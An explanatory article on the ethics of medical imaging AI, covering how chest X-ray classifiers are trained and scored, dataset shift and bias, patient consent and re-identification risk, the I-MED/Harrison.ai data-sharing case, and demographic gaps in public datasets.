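# Ethics of data collection, model development and evaluation in medical imaging AI

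## How an imaging AI system is built, tested and judged

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an image, such as an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a mammogram or a photograph of the skin or eye, and returns a finding, such as a probability of disease, an outline around a tumour or a forecast of the patient's outcome. Radiologists have used computer aids for about 30 years. In the older ones, engineers defined the shapes and textures that the software looked for. Most current systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns which features to use from a large number of example images, as Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies. The ethics of the field concerns both the patients whose images serve as examples and the later patients whose care depends on the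 output. Developers' obligations to each group depend a good deal on technical details, most of which can be illustrated with a chest X-ray classifier.

### From the archive to the clinic

Hospitals keep their old X-rays, each with the report a radiologist wrote at the time. *CheXpert* (2019) presented a public dataset of this kind, with 224,316 chest radiographs from 65,240 patients, and it has become a standard benchmark.

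To learn from images, a network needs a label for each one. Expert labels are expensive, so the *CheXpert* team wrote a program to extract labels from the radiology reports. *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) describes the steps. The program searches the "Impression" section, where the radiologist sums up the examination, for phrases that radiologists had listed in advance, and marks each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Every image ends up with an entry for each of 14 observations, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). A report reading "small left effusion, cannot exclude pneumonia" would be marked positive for effusion and uncertain for pneumonia.

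Such a label records what the radiologist wrote, which may differ from what the image shows. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that the radiologist may have relied on blood tests or other results, perhaps more than on the image.

During training, the software feeds an image to the network, compares the 14 probabilities it produces with the 14 labels, and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, often millions of them) to reduce the error. It repeats these steps with many images. The network can learn to use any feature of the images that reduces the error, whether or not that feature is a sign of disease. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that some models have scored well by exploiting text markers embedded in the X-rays in *CheXpert* and other datasets.

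Developers use the training set to fit the model's weights, the validation set to monitor progress during training, and the test set only at the end. For *CheXpert*, *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) reports 200 studies (single examinations) in the validation set and 500 in the test set, with almost all the rest used for training. Label quality also differs between the sets. Three radiologists labelled the validation studies by majority vote and five labelled the test studies by consensus, while the training labels came from the report-reading program.

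The five-radiologist consensus is the reference standard here, which developers treat as the truth when they score the system, although all five radiologists can agree and be wrong. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, prefer "reference standard" to the more common "ground truth" because annotators bring habits and subjective judgement to every case.

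A test set is informative only if none of its patients' images were used to train the network. If developers split images at random, two X-rays of the same person can end up in different parts, and Drukker and colleagues warn that the measured performance will then be a substantial overestimate. Developers therefore have to keep all of a patient's images in the same part. Even a properly separated test set becomes less reliable over time, because developers tend to reuse it from one version to the next. Castro and colleagues describe how this reuse leaks information about the test cases into development, until the reported performance is no longer realistic.

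To turn the finished network's probabilities into clinical decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a scan, perhaps so that a radiologist reads it sooner. Once the system is in use, new scans arrive without a reference standard, so there is much less feedback than in the laboratory. As Castro and colleagues note, this makes performance after deployment difficult or even impossible to assess.

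### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a hospital runs the classifier on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a pleural effusion. The counts below are invented.

| | Effusion | No effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80 out of 170, or about 47%. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed patients but also cause more false alarms.

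PPV depends on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a screening clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have an effusion, the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 8 of them, along with 99 healthy people. PPV drops to about 7%, so a doctor who has learned to expect about half of flags to be correct would now trust them too much.

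Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, does not reflect this. It rises slightly, from 89.0% to 89.9%. A program that cleared every patient would score 99% at the screening clinic and find no disease. The F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, falls from 0.59 to 0.14 between the two sites. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) identifies accuracy and F1 as among the most frequently used measures in comparative studies of medical image analysis. This is worrying because a published value of either may not hold at a clinic with a different prevalence.

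The main figure reported for *CheXpert* models is usually the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The 100 patients with effusion and 900 without make 90,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.93 means that the patient with effusion has the higher score in 83,700 of them.

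AUC is convenient for comparing models because it needs no threshold and does not change when only prevalence changes. But it measures only how well a model ranks patients. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same, even though a clinic that kept its old threshold would flag far fewer patients. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* therefore calls for recalibrating the scores when prevalence changes, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the condition. It also cautions that a decision rule tuned on one set of patients may not work for another.

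### Three ways for data to differ

Prevalence is one of several things that can change between the laboratory and the clinic. Castro and colleagues sort the possible mismatches by cause.

*Population shift* is a difference in who the patients are, such as when a classifier trained mostly on images of people over 60 is used in a student health centre. *Prevalence shift* is a difference in how common the disease is, as between the hospital and the screening clinic above. *Annotation shift* is a difference in how people label the same appearance, such as when senior radiologists at one hospital report a faint haze at the base of the lung as an effusion and trainees at another call it normal. Castro and colleagues also describe *acquisition shift*, which comes from different scanners and imaging protocols.

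The remedy depends on the cause of the shift. Under a pure population shift, a well-fitted model should in principle remain valid for the kinds of patient covered by its training data, but there is no guarantee for other kinds. Under a prevalence shift, developers who know the new disease rate can reweight their data to match it. For annotation shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution unless developers know how the labelling changed, and somebody may have to relabel part of the data by hand.

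The same three differences can also occur between groups of patients within one dataset. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) examined chest X-ray data in which most patients were White, ages differed significantly and disease rates varied widely. If doctors had also underdiagnosed some groups, as the research it discusses assumed, those groups' labels would be wrong more often. The paper concludes that the differences in population and prevalence are enough to make a single threshold perform unequally across groups. Mislabelling is a separate problem that is much harder to handle.

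The data alone won't show which explanation is right. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit any training dataset equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing how the hospital admitted, diagnosed and labelled its patients.

### What "bias" means

Writers on medical AI use "bias" in at least three senses, often in the same paragraph.

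To a statistician, bias is error in a consistent direction, whether or not anyone involved is prejudiced. *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (2025), an international review, describes it in modelling terms as the distance between the prediction and the actual value. An estimate of performance can also be biased, for example when a random split puts one patient's X-rays in both the training and test sets.

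Psychologists and clinicians use "bias" to describe people's prejudices or simply their habits. Drukker and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who settles on a diagnosis because the case looks like a textbook example or because a similar patient comes to mind. Bias can also be institutional, as when a hospital treats social groups differently merely by following its existing rules. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's answer over contrary evidence, is a particular concern in radiology.

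In the ethical debate, "bias" usually means that a system works worse for some groups of patients. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients with effusion belong to one group and 20 to another. If the classifier flags 68 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, its sensitivity is 85% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller. The table above, which combines the groups, would not change. The affected group may be demographic, or it may be patients with an unrecorded variety of the disease, a problem known as hidden stratification.

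The three senses do not always coincide. In a hypothetical case from Drukker and colleagues, COVID-19 tests at clinics in a poor area miss many infections, so only very sick patients, whose X-rays are easier to read, receive a diagnosis. A classifier that treats everyone alike will then appear more sensitive at those clinics, but the difference is a statistical artefact. Conversely, if doctors have overlooked a disease in some group and their diagnoses serve as the reference standard, a classifier that repeats the oversight is scored as correct.

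Drukker and colleagues, a team that included physicians, statisticians and staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, catalogued 29 sources of bias across five steps: data collection, data preparation and annotation, model development, model evaluation, and deployment. Many of the 29 can enter at more than one step, but nine arise mainly during data collection, before there is a model to inspect. These counts are little guide to how often each source occurs or how much harm it does.

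### Four ethical risks

Nuclear medicine makes images with small amounts of radioactive tracer, as in PET. Its US-based professional body, the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging, set up an AI task force, whose conclusions appear in Herington, McCradden and colleagues (2023), *Ethical considerations for artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The task force named four major risks in building and testing these systems, and attached preliminary recommendations for developers:

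- the privacy of the people whose data developers use
- the quality of the data and the efficacy of the model
- fairness toward marginalised populations
- transparency about clinical performance

A companion paper by Herington, McCradden, Creel and colleagues has a different list for the deployment stage. It keeps fairness and transparency, and adds the autonomy of patients and clinicians and the accountability of physicians and developers.

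Herington and colleagues base the four risks on the traditional principles of medical and research ethics and on the need for health justice. The four standard principles of medical ethics are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice, and Brady and colleagues apply them to radiology AI. The classic source for research ethics in the United States is the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. Its three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (which includes "do not harm") and justice.

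Imaging AI needs both traditions because it reuses images taken for patient care. The Belmont Report separates practice, which aims only at the well-being of the individual patient, from research, which aims at generalisable knowledge. When a radiographer X-rays the chest of a patient with a cough, that is practice. Years later, a developer uses the X-ray to build a classifier, a project that may never benefit the patient.

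Most of the risks correspond fairly directly to a principle. Privacy falls under respect for persons, which in most research requires that people take part voluntarily and with adequate information. Data quality and efficacy fall under beneficence, since a poor classifier misses disease and sends healthy people for further tests. Fairness falls under justice, which the Belmont Report introduces with the question "Who ought to receive the benefits of research and bear its burdens?" Transparency fits less neatly under one principle. The Belmont Report counts withholding information that someone needs for a considered judgement as a lack of respect, but transparency also matters for safety, because a doctor who doesn't know the PPV at their own clinic can't tell how far to trust a flag.

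The principles can also conflict. Under *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2019), an earlier statement by European and North American societies, radiologists have a moral duty to use their data for the benefit of patients and the common good, and an equal duty to avoid uses that harm patients or discriminate against them. Geis, Brady and colleagues also warned in the statement that a very broad demand for transparency could expose personal data hidden in the underlying datasets. Principles also conflict at the start of the process, when consent is decided. Brady and colleagues see the choice between informed, opt-out and presumed consent as weighing the benefit to society against the patient's autonomy, and countries balance these differently.

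## Consent and privacy when patients' scans become training data

A hospital can often lawfully share a patient's scan with an AI developer without asking the patient. An ethics board may waive consent, or the hospital may remove enough identifying detail that the law no longer treats the scan as information about a person. How well this protects patients depends on whether anyone could still work out whose scan it is.

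### From the hospital archive to the developer

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA governs what hospitals do with medical records, and the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people. Both exempt de-identified data (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024, *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*). To release identifiable records for research, a hospital generally needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. But if it removes 18 listed identifiers, such as names and record numbers, and has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify anyone, HIPAA lets it release the data freely. The Common Rule doesn't count a study as research on people if the researchers can't readily identify the subjects, so it requires neither consent nor ethics review for such a study.

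European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a scan is still personal data even when a code replaces the patient's name, so anyone who uses it needs a lawful basis, such as consent.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, studied head scans from 600 patients. Review boards at Johns Hopkins University approved the work and waived informed consent. One of the study's three sources was a collection of 33,128 CT scans from 25,864 emergency patients, who would have been hard to contact individually. For another source, the team set up a data transfer agreement with the University of Pennsylvania.

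De-identification starts with the header, the part of an image file that holds text fields such as name and birth date. Software can blank these fields or replace them with codes. Text burned into the image by the scanner is harder to remove, because software first has to find it among the pixels. In 2017 Google and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were two days from publishing 100,000 chest X-rays when the NIH warned that the images still contained personal information, and the release was cancelled (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*). In ChestX-ray14, a public NIH dataset, numbers replace the names and black boxes cover personal details in the images.

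Staff can also bypass the whole procedure. In November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York disclosed that people had entered radiology patients' information into AI tools without permission and against its policy. The data included diagnoses and medical record numbers but no names (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

### Matching a face to a scan

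To re-identify a scan, an attacker needs a distinctive feature in the image, a second source that links that feature to a name, and a way to match the two. For example, a head MRI captures the shape of the face, which face-recognition software can match to named photographs on social media. If the match is correct, the attacker learns whatever the dataset records about that person, such as a diagnosis or genetic data.

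Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, tested whether 84 volunteers could be identified from recent head MRIs. They photographed each volunteer from five angles, rebuilt a three-dimensional face from each MRI, and used Microsoft's commercial software to match the photographs to the rebuilt faces. The software's top match was correct for 70 people (83%), and the right scan was among its top five for 80.

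The same group matched 97% of 157 people in a 2021 follow-up. Microsoft has since restricted access to its software, but Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues still matched 58–59% of 182 people with free, open-source programs (*Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, 2025).

These rates come from small pools of candidates. Jwa and colleagues simulated larger pools, starting from the results for scans in which researchers had replaced the person's face with an average one. The simulated match rate fell from 37.6% among 157 people to 0.6% among 865,000, roughly the number of adults aged 20–49 in the Pittsburgh area. The exact percentages are rough because the simulated people were lists of random numbers, but it is hard to dispute that the match rate falls as the pool grows.

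Which result matters more depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who knows that a colleague joined a study of 84 people has to compare the colleague's photograph with only 84 scans, much as in the 2019 experiment. Matching an unnamed scan to one person in a whole city is much harder. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* also makes this distinction. The low simulated rates should therefore do little to reassure participants whose employers or relatives know they joined the study.

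The usual defence is "defacing", which removes or blurs the face in the scan. In the 2021 follow-up, match rates fell to between 3% and 10%, depending on the tool, but rose to 28–38% when the researchers filled in an average face. For CT scans of head and neck cancer patients, *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025) reports that matches between a patient's original and defaced images fell from 97% to 4%.

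Defacing can also damage the data. Wang and colleagues found that QuickShear, a tool that cuts the face away, reduced the overlap between AI-drawn and expert-drawn brain outlines by up to 9%, and that 14–19% of the scans it processed failed quality control. A tool that substitutes an average face had no failures and kept performance within 3–5% of the original. Substitution seems the better compromise for brain imaging, though it does not hide features inside the skull.

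### Matching one scan to another

The ribs and lungs in chest X-rays are distinctive enough to link images of the same person, even though no face is visible. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network on 800,000 pairs of X-rays from ChestX-ray14, half of them showing the same person twice. The network correctly classified 95.55% of 100,000 new pairs from other patients as showing the same person or different people, with an AUC of 0.994. A variant of the network matched 86% of same-person pairs taken twelve years apart.

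Half of the test pairs came from the same patient, a far higher share than an attacker would face. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one X-ray against all 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 would produce about 2,000 false matches alongside the three or four correct ones.

Ranking the images by similarity largely avoids this problem. In a second experiment, Packhäuser and colleagues had a network search 25,596 images for the closest match to a given X-ray, and the top result came from the same patient 99.6% of the time. On *CheXpert*, a dataset from a different hospital, the figure was 94.4% with no further training. But an attacker often won't know whether the patient is in the collection, so the most similar image may be someone else's.

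The attacker also needs another X-ray of the patient, which Packhäuser and colleagues suggest could come from a stolen CD or a data breach. Even an unnamed X-ray could help, because the same patient may appear in several datasets with different details in each, which the attacker could combine. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators warn about such combinations in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026).

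Brains can be matched in the same way. In *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice*, one slice was enough to pick out 107 of 112 people from 5,770 candidates. Some developers share embeddings instead of scans. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a scan. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested embeddings from five networks, none of which had been trained to recognise people. With the most revealing network, the closest embedding came from the same person up to 99% of the time in a dataset of 69 people, and more than 90% of the time in one of 150. These datasets are small, but the results show that embeddings are not anonymous by default.

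Altering the X-ray itself makes patients somewhat harder to re-identify. The method in *LAPIS* (2026) lowered the AUC for linking two X-rays of the same person from 0.961 to 0.791, while reducing average diagnostic AUC by 0.012. A linking AUC of 0.791 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the altered X-rays retain a good deal of identifying information.

### Four ways of handling consent

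If de-identification is imperfect, it matters more whether patients had a say. The main arrangements differ in what happens when a patient does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the patient is asked | If the patient does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Whether one named project may use the scan | The scan stays out |
| Broad consent | Whether future research in general may use it | The scan stays out |
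| Opt-out | Nothing, but the hospital explains how to refuse | The scan goes in |
| Waiver | Nothing, and an ethics board decides | The scan goes in |

Specific consent gives patients the most control, but obtaining it for old archives is expensive. Some patients will have moved or died, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, which can bias the dataset. Broad consent avoids repeated requests, and US rules have recognised it since 2018 for identifiable data, with a limited ethics review of later studies. But patients give broad consent before anyone can tell them who will use their scans or for what.

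Opt-out consent keeps most scans in the dataset and lets patients refuse if they notice the offer. A notice deep in a privacy policy is little better than none. When a review board waives consent, patients have no choice, and their protection depends on the board's judgement. Releasing de-identified data can involve even less oversight, since in the United States it may not need board review.

If a patient withdraws consent after training, the hospital can delete the scan, but the network's weights already reflect it. Removing the scan's influence reliably may require retraining the network.

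### A duty to share and a say for patients

The case for sharing scans is strong. Developers need many varied scans to build better systems, and if a hospital withholds its archive, they are more likely to build and test products on patients unlike its own. Jwa and colleagues add that research ethics requires scientists to maximise the benefit from people's participation as well as protect their privacy, so needlessly tight restrictions are themselves an ethical problem. Reciprocity is another argument for sharing, since today's patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier ones.

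Patients bear the privacy risk, while much of the profit may go to a company. Brady and colleagues name discrimination, insurance costs and humiliation as possible harms if anonymity fails. Geis and colleagues want professional codes to block uses of radiology data that bring financial gain without helping patients or the common good. They also expect anyone who deploys a system to be able to say how they will notify patients about the use of their data.

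These positions conflict less than they appear to. A radiologist's duty to put data to good use justifies skipping patient consent only if asking for it would shrink or distort the dataset enough to harm later patients, which will vary from project to project. A patient would earn very little from one scan among hundreds of thousands, so giving the health system that supplied the data cheaper access seems more practical than paying patients individually.

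### I-MED and Harrison.ai

I-MED is Australia's largest imaging provider, with 250 clinics and more than 6 million procedures a year. In 2019 it announced a joint venture, Annalise.ai, with the start-up Harrison.ai. The venture's first major product reads chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on 821,681 images from I-MED and other sources.

In September 2024 the news site Crikey alleged that I-MED had handed over the scans of potentially hundreds of thousands of patients without their knowledge. Crikey's *Patients' Scan Data Used to Train AI Without Their Knowledge* (2024) found no public evidence of consent. I-MED's privacy statement mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law" but not AI training. One patient said she would probably have agreed if asked, because of her family's experience of cancer, but now trusted companies less. The privacy expert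 Bruce Baer Arnold called the practice "ethically tacky" even if it was legal, and argued that providers are custodians of patients' data, not its owners. Crikey reported that Harrison.ai's chief operating officer, in a leaked email to investors, cited a data licence agreement as the legal basis and left patient consent to I-MED.

The national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), began preliminary inquiries the day after the first story. OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, confirmed the central allegation that I-MED had shared patients' scans without notifying them or obtaining their consent. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED shared fewer than 30 million patient studies, including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds, along with a similar volume of reports.

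I-MED argued that it didn't need patients' consent, because de-identified data is not personal information under Australian law. It had scanned the records with text-recognition software, scrambled names and ID numbers, shifted dates, grouped unusual values into broad categories, and redacted text in or near the edges of images. Its contract required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and prohibited it from making patients identifiable or passing the data on. Personal information remained in a very small number of cases, and the companies deleted or de-identified it.

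The Commissioner accepted I-MED's argument and took no further action. Under the legal test, data can count as de-identified even if re-identification is possible in theory, as long as it is so impractical that it almost certainly won't happen. The OAIC stressed that it was not endorsing I-MED's practices and could still open an investigation.

None of I-MED's processing steps changed the anatomy in the scans, so the chest X-ray experiments suggest that matching would have been technically possible. An attacker would have needed another image of the patient and access to Annalise.ai's data. The finding is therefore reasonable for data in secure storage under a strict contract, but it would be much harder to defend if the same files were on a public website.

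Because the data was not "personal", the OAIC never had to decide whether patients would have expected their scans to train a commercial product. Device law offered no other check because it had no requirements on how developers source their data, according to TGA's *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2024 ministerial brief from Australia's device regulator. *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, by the consumer group CHOICE, cites the case as an example of the OAIC letting businesses "surreptitiously harvest our data".

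The question of benefit also remains open. The reporter who broke the story, writing as cmwlsn (2026), said in *Health tech company Harrison.ai lays off Aussie staff, launches US affiliate* that the company had cut Australian jobs after a $32 million federal investment meant to keep it in the country.

### Deleting patient attributes or keeping them

Leaving age, sex and race out of a dataset better protects patients' privacy, but it also makes it impossible to compare a classifier's performance across these groups. The classifier might detect 85% of effusions in one group and only 60% in another. Many public datasets already lack some of these fields. Some methods look for failing subgroups without patient attributes, but a hospital can't measure a system's sensitivity for Black women without knowing which patients are Black women.

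The simulation by Jwa and colleagues roughly estimates the privacy risk. These are the match rates for scans with a filled-in average face, as an attacker learns more about the person.

| What the attacker knows | People who fit | Simulated match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.6% |
| Woman aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.9% |
| Woman aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 2.4% |
| Black woman aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 8.6% |

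If the attacker used the defaced scans without filling in a face, the last figure would be only 0.8%. In both cases the risk is greatest for small groups, which often most need separate testing.

Deleting a field doesn't remove the information from the image. Bajar and colleagues predicted patients' recorded sex from embeddings with a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates for women and men) of 90.9% in one dataset and 95.5% in the other. A developer who deletes the sex field may therefore be unable to check whether the model performs differently for women and men, even though the model can still infer sex.

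A hospital can keep the attributes without publishing them by using a secure research environment, where approved researchers analyse data on the custodian's computers and take away only results. For head CT, *Development of a defacing algorithm* recommends keeping even defaced scans in secure archives with signed user agreements. Such agreements can forbid re-identification but can't prevent it, and vetting users takes time. Jwa and colleagues think that fully controlled access to defaced brain scans would greatly hinder science while adding little privacy. Their argument is weaker for datasets with detailed attributes, where their own simulation shows a higher risk.

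In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends only the updated weights to a coordinator, which combines them. The scans and patient attributes stay at the hospital, which can test the model's performance by group locally. But a single hospital may have too few patients in a group for a useful estimate, and Packhäuser and colleagues caution that federated training doesn't guarantee privacy unless developers combine it with other protections. The question of consent also remains, since patients' scans still train the model.

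One such protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the output reveals almost nothing about whether any one person's data was included. The noise can make a model less accurate, and it makes subgroup testing especially difficult. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of effusions its classifier detected in each group, with noise of up to three either way. If the classifier detected 68 of 80 effusions in the larger group and 12 of 20 in the smaller one, the published sensitivity would lie between 81% and 89% for the larger group and between 45% and 75% for the smaller.

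## Which patients, hospitals and scanners enter the dataset

A classifier can learn only from patients whose scans reach its developer. A patient must first be scanned at a hospital that can export its images, and the developer must then decide to keep the scan. A few of the resulting collections become public benchmarks, which many other teams reuse. Each step excludes some patients, and the exclusions are rarely random.

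### From the population to the benchmark

Datasets leave out people who aren't scanned because they live far from a scanner, can't afford an examination or decline screening. Drukker and colleagues note that press articles have also influenced women's decisions about mammography, and different groups of women may respond to them differently.

The type of hospital also affects which patients enter a dataset. ChestX-ray14 comes from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital that treats patients free of charge and selects them by whether the NIH is studying their illness, according to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. Someone with ordinary pneumonia would probably go elsewhere. MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, leans towards emergency and intensive-care patients. In the sample that *Encoding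 Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* analysed, 60.5% of the images came from portable machines, which staff mostly use when a patient is too ill to go to the X-ray room.

A hospital needs a digital archive, staff who can de-identify images, and usually some interest in research to share its scans. Small and rural hospitals tend to drop out at this stage. Drukker and colleagues use the term "activity bias" for the resulting overrepresentation of places that already archive data and build models. They compiled their catalogue of biases for the Medical Imaging Data and Resource Center, a US-funded collection that tries to correct activity bias by seeking scans from rural and community hospitals.

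Developers then discard some of the scans they receive. If they drop portable chest X-rays, they lose many of the sickest patients. Excluding patients from only one of the groups being compared causes a subtler problem. If developers remove people with heart failure from the group without pneumonia but keep them in the group with pneumonia, the network can score well by recognising heart failure instead of pneumonia.

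Even sensible exclusions can remove most of a dataset. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* kept only X-rays taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing, so that differences in view wouldn't distort its comparison of hospitals. After the study also limited which diagnoses it included and removed some images with the most common ones, 14,180 of the 224,316 images in *CheXpert* remained.

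Missing records can have the same effect as an exclusion. MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack this information. A researcher who compares results by race in this dataset is comparing only intensive-care patients, perhaps without realising it. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* pooled X-rays from several institutions, and the image files from one institution lacked sex and age for most patients.

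Other patients appear far too often. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias...?* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) reports between 1 and 89 images per person in CheXpert and between 1 and 184 in ChestX-ray14. A few people with long illnesses can therefore strongly influence what a network learns.

### Where the scans come from

Many benchmarks begin as competitions, in which organisers rank teams' algorithms on the same images. Other researchers often use the data for years afterwards. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023. The United States supplied data for 70% of the tasks, and Africa for 1.0%. Relative to population, North America had about 16 times its share, Asia had half and Africa had a tenth. The median task used data from one centre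 and two imaging devices.

The competitions also used a different mix of scans from the one US doctors order. MRI's share was 4.4 times as large, and ultrasound's was only about a sixth as large. Ultrasound is cheap and portable, so its low share probably steers research away from the clinics with the least equipment.

Datasets for particular body parts come from similar places. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) found that about 75% of public abdominal CT datasets came from the United States, Canada and Europe, with none from South Asia or most of Africa. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined 29 public skin datasets into 1,135,082 unique images. More than a third of these came from a single 2024 release, which drew mainly on US institutions. Coverage is also uneven within the United States. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the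 Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites an earlier review of 56 deep learning studies, to which 34 states contributed no patients.

A dataset's country of origin is only a rough guide to who the patients are, since one American hospital may serve a very mixed population. But researchers often can't check the mix, because many datasets include few details about the patients. Only 26% of the competition tasks that Reinke and colleagues studied reported patient age.

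Where datasets record race, sex and age, these characteristics can be correlated. In the samples used by *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, White patients account for 78% of CheXpert scans and 77% of MIMIC-CXR scans, and Black patients for 7% and 19%. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, 60% of the Black patients are women, compared with 43% of the White patients, and the Black patients are a few years younger on average. A gap between racial groups in this dataset could therefore partly reflect age or sex.

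### Changing the share of women in the training data

Women account for 40.6% of the images in CheXpert and 43.5% in ChestX-ray14, according to *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested how much such imbalances matter in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in ChestX-ray14, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set. They kept the number of images constant and used the same number of cases of each disease for men and women, so neither the amount of data nor prevalence could explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured the AUC separately for men and women.

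Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with an equal split. But training entirely on one sex gave that sex no significant gain over an equal split. They saw the same pattern in *CheXpert* and with two other types of network.

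The experiment shows that balancing the training set helps, but a model trained on balanced data can still perform unequally for women and men. Weng and colleagues tested this using one X-ray per patient, so that people with many scans no longer dominated the data. In ChestX-ray14, their classifiers for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) worked better for men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, they worked better for women.

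Anatomy is unlikely to be the main cause, because the gap did not favour the same sex in both datasets. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs, so Weng and colleagues tested its effect by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image. This slightly reduced performance for both sexes but didn't close the gap. They also trained pneumothorax classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on ChestX-ray14, regardless of which dataset was used for training. This suggests a problem in the ChestX-ray14 images or labels, which a better mix of training patients wouldn't fix. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) similarly concludes from the wider research that balancing groups is among the most robust remedies for bias in chest X-ray classifiers, but that it did not remove the gaps Larrazabal and colleagues had observed.

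### Age gaps in public chest X-ray datasets

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) also compared results by age and sex. It trained a separate network on each dataset and averaged the AUC over six labels. The third dataset below, PadChest, comes from a Spanish hospital.

| Group | *CheXpert*: share, AUC | ChestX-ray14: share, AUC | PadChest: share, AUC |
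|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 6.3%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 31.1%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746 | 11.9%, 0.612 | 62.6%, 0.824 |
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798 | 45.4%, 0.901 | 52.9%, 0.913 |
| Men | 65.6%, 0.853 | 54.6%, 0.933 | 47.1%, 0.958 |

In all three datasets, the classifier performed worse on patients under 40 and over 65 than on those in between. The gap can be more serious once a threshold is set. Among the over-65s in ChestX-ray14, average specificity was 10.3%, so the classifier wrongly flagged about nine in ten cases that lacked the finding in question.

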